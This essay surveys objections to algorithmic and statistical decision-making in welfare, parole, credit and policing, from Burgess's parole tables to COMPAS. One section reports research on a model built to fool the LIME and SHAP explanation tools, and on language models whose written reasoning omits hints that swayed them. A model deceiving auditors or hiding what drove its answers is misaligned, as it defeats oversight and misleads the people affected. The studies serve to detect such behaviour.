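In *Beyond Transparency* (2025), Zeynep Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, objects to the power this gives the agency. She accepts that a correct counterfactual helps people get what they want. But somebody chooses which one to offer, and the recipient can't examine the reasoning behind it. She imagines a child-protection system that tells parents what to change to keep their child. They might have to move house or begin mental health treatment without understanding why it would help, and they could hardly refuse. By obeying, they would also make the model's pattern look more accurate, which would make it harder to reform.

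She also thinks publishing technical details isn't enough, because only experts can use them, and many of those experts work for private companies. She wants governments to justify the whole system in terms of who gains, who loses and which political standards it meets. Her main example is an American policy announced in March 2025, under which the State Department used AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. Within about six weeks, 1,400 visas had reportedly been revoked, and students received no evidence. Publishing the phrases the AI looked for would have helped some students delete old posts, but the public still wouldn't have known who decided what counts as support, or how many mistakes the government would accept.

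Voters and legislators need a justification of the whole system, but that is little use to a student who lost her visa because the AI misread a joke. She needs to know which post was misread. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that disclosing the substitutes and procedures behind decisions meets both needs, because it exposes bias and lets people challenge the basis of a mistake.

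Explanations added to a model can also be false. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a deliberately racist model for judging defendants, then applied two widely used explanation tools, LIME and SHAP. These tools make many slightly altered copies of a case and measure how the model's answers change. The copies tend to look unlike real records, so the researchers trained their model to recognise them. The model used race to judge real defendants and a harmless factor to judge the altered copies, and the tools often reported the harmless factor as the main one. An agency is unlikely to cheat so elaborately, but a supplier might do so to protect its contract. An auditor should therefore test the model on realistic cases as well as read its explanations.

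### An oracle that explains itself

The Zande poison oracle's only answer was whether a fowl lived or died. People had to supply any explanation themselves, usually after something had gone wrong. A language model can give a verdict with a page of reasons that cite the claimant's circumstances and the relevant regulation. This seems to meet the demand for reasons in full, as long as the verdict depended on those reasons.

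In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning the model had written before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 39 per cent. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so readers cannot take length as a sign of honesty.

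In 2025, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked language models whether one thing was bigger, longer or later than another, then asked the same question the other way round, much as the Azande did with their fowls. Some models consistently said yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13 per cent of question pairs with GPT-4o mini, a small model, but in only 0.04 per cent with a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasons at length. As with the fowls, answers that were consistent with each other could still be wrong.

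Other researchers at Anthropic looked inside a model while it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total and another calculated the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model's output described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The answer was correct and the method was valid, but the model hadn't used it. People who explained their choice of stockings made the same kind of mistake.

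Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, however, found in 2025 that a model's written steps reveal much more about how it reached an answer when the task is too hard to do without them. A routine benefit claim may not be that hard, so a model could decide it without needing the reasons it writes down. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. An agency can repeat the tests with its own model and cases.

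Hill suspects that fluent explanations can be worse than none, because a plausible reason hides the parts of the process that would alarm people. When a score comes without a reason, people can at least see that something is missing. An early example of such an explanation came from the bird-recognition program that cited a black cheek patch as the reason for its answer.

Still, a reason can be good even if it didn't produce the decision. If a model writes that a claimant's savings exceed the legal limit, a caseworker can look up the limit and the bank balance. If both are as stated, the refusal is justified, whatever happened inside the model. Appeal tribunals similarly examine a human official's stated grounds rather than the official's actual thought process. A language model's reasons may therefore be more useful than a fraud score, provided an official checks and takes responsibility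 for them. For example, when ChatGPT connected a museum's new heating system with diversity, anyone who read the explanation could have seen that it was weak.

This defence works best when the rule leaves little room for judgement. Where an official must decide whether a story is credible or a hardship is exceptional, a model can give plausible reasons for either answer, and checking those reasons won't reveal why it produced one rather than the other. Suppose an agency runs 1,000 such cases through the model twice, changing only the claimants' names from typically Dutch to typically Moroccan. The model refuses 80 claims with the Dutch names and 120 with the Moroccan names, and every refusal cites a missing document or an inconsistent date. Each refusal might be upheld on appeal, and only the comparison would show that at least 40 people had been refused because of their names.

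## Earlier objections to judging people by statistics

A model that refuses more claims from people with Moroccan names would be unfair even if anyone could read its formula. Critics were already making objections of this kind when officials scored people with pencil and paper, so the complaint that algorithms are modern oracles has many predecessors that didn't depend on opacity.

### Scores that anyone could add up

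In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men whom Illinois had paroled. *Parole Prediction* (Schuessler, 1955) describes his scoring method. Burgess sorted the men by 21 facts, including type of offence, nationality and number of associates. He gave a man one point for each fact on which men in the same category had broken parole less often than average. In his table, 1.5 per cent of the 68 men with 16 points or more broke parole, compared with 76 per cent of the 25 men with four points or fewer.

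The ranking is striking, but it was much less useful for predicting what a given man would do. The table covers 1,000 men, about 285 of whom broke parole, so someone who expected every man to succeed would have been wrong about 285 times. Someone who expected failure from men with six points or fewer, the only groups in which most men failed, would have been wrong 243 times, or 15 per cent less often. In 1949 Lloyd Ohlin and Otis Dudley Duncan did the same kind of calculation for 22 published tables and found an average reduction in errors of 16 per cent.

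The tables also became less accurate over time. Barkev Sanders built one from federal prisoners released in a single year, but when he tried it on prisoners released over the next six months, it no longer ranked them reliably by risk. An Illinois table from 1938 predicted too many violations because parolees with every score had begun to behave better. Although everyone concerned could read these tables, nobody could detect the problem that way.

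The psychologist Paul Meehl gave formulas a stronger defence in 1954. His book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about twenty studies comparing simple formulas with expert judgement. In nearly all of them, the formula did as well as the experts or better. A review in 2000 covered 136 studies. Rona-Tas, in *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination*, counts up to half of these as wins for the formula and at most one in seven as wins for the humans, with the rest roughly level. Critics of statistical judgement therefore can't simply recommend going back to experienced officials on grounds of accuracy.

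### A sorcerer in the courtroom

The legal scholar Laurence Tribe came closest of the older critics to the comparison with divination. In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), he warned that jurors may believe a mathematical argument because they can't follow it. At the 1899 trial of Alfred Dreyfus, a French officer falsely accused of spying, a prosecution witness found four coincidences among the letters of an incriminating document. He calculated the chance of this as 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. But that is the chance of four coincidences in four attempts, and he had 26 letters to search, so finding four was more likely than not. Lawyers on both sides said they hadn't understood a word of his testimony, and the judges convicted Dreyfus.

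Tribe's other main example is *People v. Collins* (1968). A young blonde woman with a ponytail had robbed an elderly woman in California and escaped in a partly yellow car, driven by a black man with a beard and moustache. The police arrested a couple who roughly fitted the description. At their trial the prosecutor gave each of six features a probability and multiplied them:

1/10 × 1/4 × 1/10 × 1/3 × 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/12,000,000

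The prosecutor told the jury that the couple had one chance in 12 million of being innocent. He got this figure by multiplying the probabilities of six features, but he had no evidence for any of them, and the features overlapped, since many men with beards also have moustaches. Even if one couple in 12 million did match the description, about two would match among 24 million couples, and a couple picked out only for matching would have an even chance of being innocent.

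California's Supreme Court overturned the conviction and called mathematics "a veritable sorcerer in our computerized society". Tribe had drafted much of the court's opinion as a law clerk, though he didn't disclose this until 2004. The case suggests that publishing a formula isn't enough. The prosecutor hid nothing, and any juror could have redone the multiplication, but the couple needed someone with the training to see that the calculation was nonsense.

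Tribe also had an objection that would hold even if the arithmetic were correct. He saw a criminal trial as partly a ritual that expresses respect for the accused. Jurors who convict after saying they are 95 per cent sure are telling the defendant that they accept a one in twenty risk of punishing him wrongly. Jurors who feel certain may make just as many mistakes, but they haven't decided in advance that the mistakes are acceptable. Tribe even found "a wisdom of sorts" in trial by battle, because it expressed what people at the time believed.

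Tribe's argument is hard to extend to a benefits office. He aimed it at serious criminal cases, and a wrongly accused claimant gains nothing when officials keep quiet about how unsure they are. A minister who has to announce that four out of five flags are wrong may well order more careful checks. Tribe acknowledged that such openness can create pressure for reform.

### Treating people as individuals

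Many people's first complaint about a score is that it describes somebody else. Barbara Underwood's "Law and the Crystal Ball" (1979) discusses this complaint in relation to decisions, such as granting credit or parole, that depend on predicting what a person will do. Predicting a woman's behaviour from what similar people did seems to treat her as an object whose course is already fixed, when she could still choose to keep her word. It seems worse if the prediction rests on facts she can't change, such as her age. Véliz now makes almost the same complaint about AI.

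A formula can also miss what is unusual about a person. Meehl himself gave the standard example, in which an equation puts the chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90 per cent. No sensible person would rely on it after hearing that the professor had just broken his leg. This is a good argument for letting officials override a score, but officials often see such exceptions where there are none, as most judges in the bail research did when they overrode the algorithm.

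The legal scholar Frederick Schauer rejects any contrast between judging people individually and judging them by statistics. In the Harvard Gazette (2003), he gives the example of a law that singles out pit bulls because they attack more often than other dogs. He thinks such a law is reasonable, even though it is unfair to a gentle pit bull. In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, he argues that people who claim to judge each case on its merits are relying on generalisations of their own. An interviewer who trusts an applicant with a steady gaze is generalising from earlier applicants, probably without having counted how many of them turned out well. *Generalizing Disability*, a review of the book, notes that he considers classification inevitable and sometimes desirable.

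Schauer judges a generalisation by whether it has a sound statistical basis. By that standard, horoscopes are faulty because birth signs predict nothing, not because they group people together.

The history partly supports him. Gross (2008) discusses Harcourt's account, in which actuarial methods entered criminal justice as an outgrowth of the movement to individualise punishment. Parole boards wanted to fit the length of a sentence to the man as well as the crime, so they had to guess how he would behave, and Burgess's table helped them guess better.

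Still, Schauer's argument doesn't fully explain why courts resist bare statistics. Suppose a blue bus runs a man over, and one company operates four-fifths of the blue buses in town. Few courts would hold that company liable on this evidence alone, although they might well accept the word of a witness who identified the bus as the company's and is right four times out of five. In 2012 David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher pointed out that if the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, whereas the first company's share of the buses would have been the same.

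A fraud score based on age, postcode and family size has the same weakness as the bus statistics, because an honest woman gets the same score as a cheat in the same circumstances. A payslip that doesn't match the employer's records is more like the witness, since there would probably be no mismatch if the claimant had told the truth. An agency can reasonably use the score to decide whose payslip to check, but it needs evidence like the mismatched payslip before it penalises anyone. This holds whether the score comes from a neural network or a sheet of paper.

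### Points without an explanation

Lenders adopted credit scoring more slowly than its inventors hoped. In 1958 the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac, who founded the company behind the FICO score, wrote to the 50 biggest American lenders about their new method, and only one replied. According to Poon (2017), the early commercial "scorecard" was a sheet of cardboard that listed the points for each answer on an application, and the lender added them up.

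Noel Capon, a business scholar, became the best-known critic of credit scoring. In *Discrimination in Screening of Credit Applicants* (1978), he warned that a points system can be objective and still discriminate arbitrarily against individuals. He went further in the *Journal of Marketing* in 1982, attacking the "brute force empiricism" of developers who put whatever they had on file into a statistical program and kept anything that correlated with repayment. A person could lose points for renting her home or living in the wrong zip code, and nobody had to explain what either had to do with paying her debts. Capon wanted lenders to use facts whose connection to repayment they could explain.

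This is the complaint Marcus made about livers in Cicero's treatise, and Fair answered it much as Quintus would have. According to Rona-Tas, Fair argued at congressional hearings in 1979 that lenders should be free to use any fact that improves the prediction, including race, sex and religion, because better predictions make loans cheaper. If accuracy is the only test, lenders have no reason to leave out race when it helps. American law had already forbidden them to use it, so Congress clearly thought that some accurate predictors were unacceptable.

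Capon's remedy has its own problem, because people are good at inventing explanations. A lender could say that renters move house more often and are harder to trace. That is plausible and might even be true, but it would not help a tenant who has been reliable for twenty years.

Rona-Tas also found an arbitrariness that Capon's test would not detect. He applied three standard statistical methods to the same British loan data. All three classified the same half of the borrowers correctly and the same one in eight or so incorrectly. For the remaining 38 per cent, the result depended on the method. Even if a lender had published every weight, a rejected borrower in that group would have been rejected partly because of an analyst's choice of method, which had nothing to do with her.

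### Sorting and power

Some critics cared less about whether scores were accurate than about who did the scoring. In *The Panoptic Sort* (1993), the communication scholar Oscar Gandy described how companies and governments collect records about people, sort those people into categories and estimate each person's value to the institution. People with low estimates get worse offers or none, and they rarely find out what others were offered. A more accurate system doesn't help them, because it only makes the institution better at serving its own ends.

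Defenders can reply that sorting has also expanded opportunities. Rona-Tas explains that scoring made it cheap to screen applicants for small loans, which helped credit cards spread, and that the proportion of minority borrowers stayed the same or in some cases rose. That is a real benefit, but it leaves open Gandy's question about who decides what the sorting is for. Banks, for instance, score people on whether they will miss payments, although a customer who sometimes pays late can be more profitable than one who never does.

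The legal scholars Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon saw a similar change in criminal justice. In a 1992 article they described a "new penology", in which officials had largely given up on understanding or reforming offenders and aimed to manage groups of them according to risk. Officials once took a high rate of parolees returning to prison as a sign that parole was failing. Under the new approach, they could present the same rate as proof that parole was catching dangerous people. Being able to claim success whether the rate rises or falls protects an agency more durably than any of the Zande excuses could.

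In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch published documents about a project at Britain's Ministry of Justice that used records on a very large number of people to estimate who might commit murder. The ministry said the project was only research. If it ever leads to decisions, Feeley and Simon's objection would apply even to a model that was fully understandable, because the model's purpose would be to manage people for crimes they haven't committed.

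### Searches that produce their own statistics

Bernard Harcourt's objection, the most mathematical, is that profiling can make the profiled group overrepresented among those caught. Suppose that 8 per cent of one group of 10,000 people and 6 per cent of another group of the same size are breaking some law, and that the police can search 1,000 people. If they search 500 from each group, they will catch 40 and 30 offenders, or 70 in all. If they search only the first group, they will catch 80, so profiling seems to work, but everyone caught will come from a group that contains only 800 of the 1,400 offenders, or 57 per cent.

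Anyone who reads the arrest figures will conclude that the first group commits all the crime. Harcourt calls the likely result a "ratchet effect", which Diggit Magazine quotes him as defining as a "disproportionality that grows over time". Suppose the police start by dividing their searches equally, and each year afterwards divide them in proportion to the previous year's catches. In year n, the first group's share of those caught is

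8ⁿ / (8ⁿ + 6ⁿ)

This gives 57 per cent in the first year, 64 in the second, 70 in the third and 81 in the fifth, though nobody has changed their behaviour.

The police could avoid this by counting catches per search, which stay at 8 and 6 in every hundred throughout. *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2018) replies to Harcourt along these lines, objecting that the ratchet argument assumes both that the police make an obvious mistake and that profiling deters nobody. The criticism of the model is fair, but it is rather generous to real police forces, since a force can correct the mistake only if it records its unsuccessful searches as carefully as its arrests.

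Harcourt also claims in *Against Prediction* that profiling can increase crime even when it is accurate. In a review titled *Harcourt contra divinationem* ("Harcourt against divination"), Shalizi explains that police who watch one group more closely must watch everyone else less. For example, if a minority of 2,000 people offends at 8 per cent and a majority of 8,000 at 6 per cent, there are 640 offenders. Profiling deters some of the minority, whose rate falls to 5 per cent, but the majority notice that they are being watched less, and their rate rises to 7 per cent. There are now 100 offenders in the minority and 560 in the majority, or 660 in total.

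Whether this happens depends on how strongly each group responds to the risk of being caught. The economic reply is that profiling is always efficient if the police take these responses into account. Moskos, a former police officer who teaches criminal justice, finds Harcourt's claim more intriguing in theory than in practice. Shalizi points out that nobody has measured these responses for most crimes, so supporters of profiling have no more evidence than Harcourt does. The burden of proof therefore remains with the agency that wants to profile.

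Harcourt is a severe critic of statistical prediction, but he thinks that going back to police officers' instincts would replace predictions that the public can examine with ones that it can't. Shalizi notes this point with approval. Harcourt would prefer officials to stop predicting where they can, for example by searching people at random.

### Unequal burdens

A published formula can contain obvious prejudice. Burgess's categories included nationality and social types such as "hobo" and "ne'er-do-well". *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2026) places his work in the history of eugenic criminology, which blamed crime on supposedly inherited defects.

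Later scores dropped such labels but kept many traits that people don't choose. In 2014 the legal scholar Sonja Starr objected to the risk scores that American judges were beginning to use in sentencing. Many of these scores added points for being young, male, unemployed or poorly educated, so two people with the same record who committed the same crime could get different sentences because one had a job. Starr argued that this breached the constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In 1983 the Supreme Court had ruled that Georgia couldn't lump a man who was unable to pay his fine together with other poor people and imprison him as dangerous. Dawinder Sidhu makes a related objection, summarised by the Pacific Legal Foundation, that such scores punish people for accidents of birth and assume that people don't change.

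Starr also argued that the scores measured the wrong thing. A judge choosing between two and four years in prison needs to know how much crime the extra two years would prevent, but a score estimates only how likely the defendant is to offend again. Suppose one man's risk would be 60 per cent after either sentence, and another's would fall from 40 to 20 per cent with the longer one. The extra time would bring more lasting safety in the second case, even though the first man has the worse score.

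An experiment from 2020 suggests that risk assessments don't simply make judges more consistent in weighing things they already consider, such as a defendant's age and job. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave judges descriptions of an imaginary defendant, with or without a risk assessment. The assessment made judges less likely to imprison the defendant if he was relatively well off, and more likely if he was poor.

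The best-known dispute about unequal errors concerns COMPAS, the secret score in *State v. Loomis*. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Police arrested them again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Had a medium or high score, among those with no new arrest | 44.9% | 23.5% |
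| Had a low score, among those with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Had a new arrest, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, both used correct figures. ProPublica stressed the second row, which shows that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been marked as risky. Northpointe stressed the last row and considered the score fair because a medium or high score meant about the same thing for a black defendant as for a white one.

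Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, then proved that no score can satisfy both sides unless the groups have the same rate of rearrest or the predictions are perfect. Let b be a group's rate of rearrest, s the share of future arrests that the score catches, and v the share of its warnings that prove correct. The share of harmless people whom it wrongly marks as risky must be

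f = s × b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v

Suppose two racial groups each have 1,000 people, with rearrest rates of 50 per cent in the first and 30 per cent in the second. In each group, a score marks as high risk 60 per cent of the people who are rearrested, and 60 per cent of the people it marks are rearrested. In the first group it marks 500 people, including 200 of the 500 who are not rearrested (40 per cent). In the second it marks 300, including 120 of the 700 who are not rearrested (17 per cent). A court could equalise these error rates by using a higher threshold for the first group, but it would then treat people with the same risk differently because of their race.

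This proof holds whether or not the formula is secret. The simple open formula that Dressel and Farid tested against COMPAS produced a similar gap. The proof also takes the arrest figures as given. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, as Harcourt would suspect, then the first row of the table partly reflects police behaviour, which distorts every later row.

### Groups that nobody can see

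The forms Starr criticised were readable and used familiar categories such as unemployment, but learned models can sort people into groups that have no name. The Oxford legal scholar Sandra Wachter, in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), argues that discrimination law isn't ready for this. A model might mark down people who fill in forms late at night on an old phone and scroll slowly. These people don't know the group exists, so they can't find each other or deliberately leave it. A member could buy a new phone, but only if she knew that it mattered, which is why Wachter calls the trait artificially immutable.

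Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, helps to explain why this is unfair. She argues that the right to be treated as an individual allows statistical prediction as long as citizens can anticipate which facts will count against them and act to avoid them. A published scorecard meets this condition if it penalises missed payments, but not if it penalises nationality, because nobody can act to avoid that. A hidden model fails even if the facts it uses are easy to change, because citizens can't anticipate which ones will count against them.

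Disclosure would help only up to a point. No one could have worked out from a list of the 315 facts in Rotterdam's welfare model which combination had counted against her.

The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that arbitrary rules become a serious wrong when the same rule shuts a person out everywhere. Perhaps nameless groups are less worrying than familiar ones when a woman rejected by one lender for her old phone can try another that ignores it. But a state benefit has only one provider, and even where there are several, their models may fail in the same way. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes. Someone refused by one supplier's model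 therefore can't count on a different result from a competitor's.

Under American rules on "disparate impact", a person can use figures on outcomes to challenge a practice that harms one group much more than another, even if nobody intended the harm and she doesn't know the formula behind it. But she needs figures for her group, and nobody has thought to count Wachter's slow scrollers. The protection has also weakened for familiar groups, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give enforcement of these rules a low priority.

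### Which objections need a black box

Most of the older objections apply to Burgess's table as much as to a neural network.

| Objection | Target | Does accuracy answer it? | Does transparency answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mystifying numbers | Belief in figures that people can't follow | No, since people can also overrate a correct figure | Only if someone competent checks them |
| Individual treatment | Judging a person by what similar people did | Partly, for those who accept Schauer's reply | No |
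| Missing causal link | Correlations that nobody has explained | Fair thought so, but Capon did not | No, it exposes the gap |
| Sorting and power | Institutions that rank people for their own ends | No, it can make the ranking more powerful | Partly, by giving opponents something to dispute |
| Self-confirming enforcement | Searches that shape the crime figures | Only if the test includes people nobody profiled | Partly, if police publish their fruitless searches |
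| Unequal treatment | Burdens that fall harder on some groups | Only if predictions are almost perfect | No, though it helps to prove the inequality |
| Unrecognisable groups | Categories that people can't see or leave | No | Partly, if the categories make sense to people |
| Superstition | Trust without results, and decisions that nobody owns | It answers the charge about trust, if officials act on the tests | Partly, by showing who made the choices |

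Only the objection about unrecognisable groups depends heavily on opacity, and there complexity matters more than secrecy. The complaint about mystifying numbers depends on a milder opacity that comes from a lack of training.

The superstition comparison raises the question of why officials keep a method after it has stopped working. Older critics seldom asked this, though they had good material for an answer. Illinois found that its parole table was out of date, and Ohlin devised a way to correct it every year from the latest results, which is the opposite of what an oracle's clients do. By contrast, the parole officials whom Feeley and Simon describe could redefine failure as success. Both groups used simple statistics, so the difference must lie in how each agency treated poor results.

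It also draws attention to people who disown their decisions, a point Rona-Tas had made earlier. In 1974 a spokesman for the lending industry complained to Congress that fixed formulas would take away creditors' freedom to lend their own money as they liked. Lenders later found that giving up this freedom suited them. Although the formulas were simple enough for a clerk to add up, a lender that followed an approved scoring system had a defence against discrimination suits, and its staff could blame the standard method when loans went bad.

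The comparison leaves out discrimination. An agency could answer every part of the charge of superstition by testing its model every year, acting on the results and putting a named official in charge. The model's errors might still fall twice as often on honest people from one group as on those from another. The poison oracle does better on this measure if the fowls die at random, because an innocent man, once accused, then faces the same chance of a guilty verdict whatever his family or origin. The prejudice in that system lay with the accusers, who decided which names to put to the oracle.
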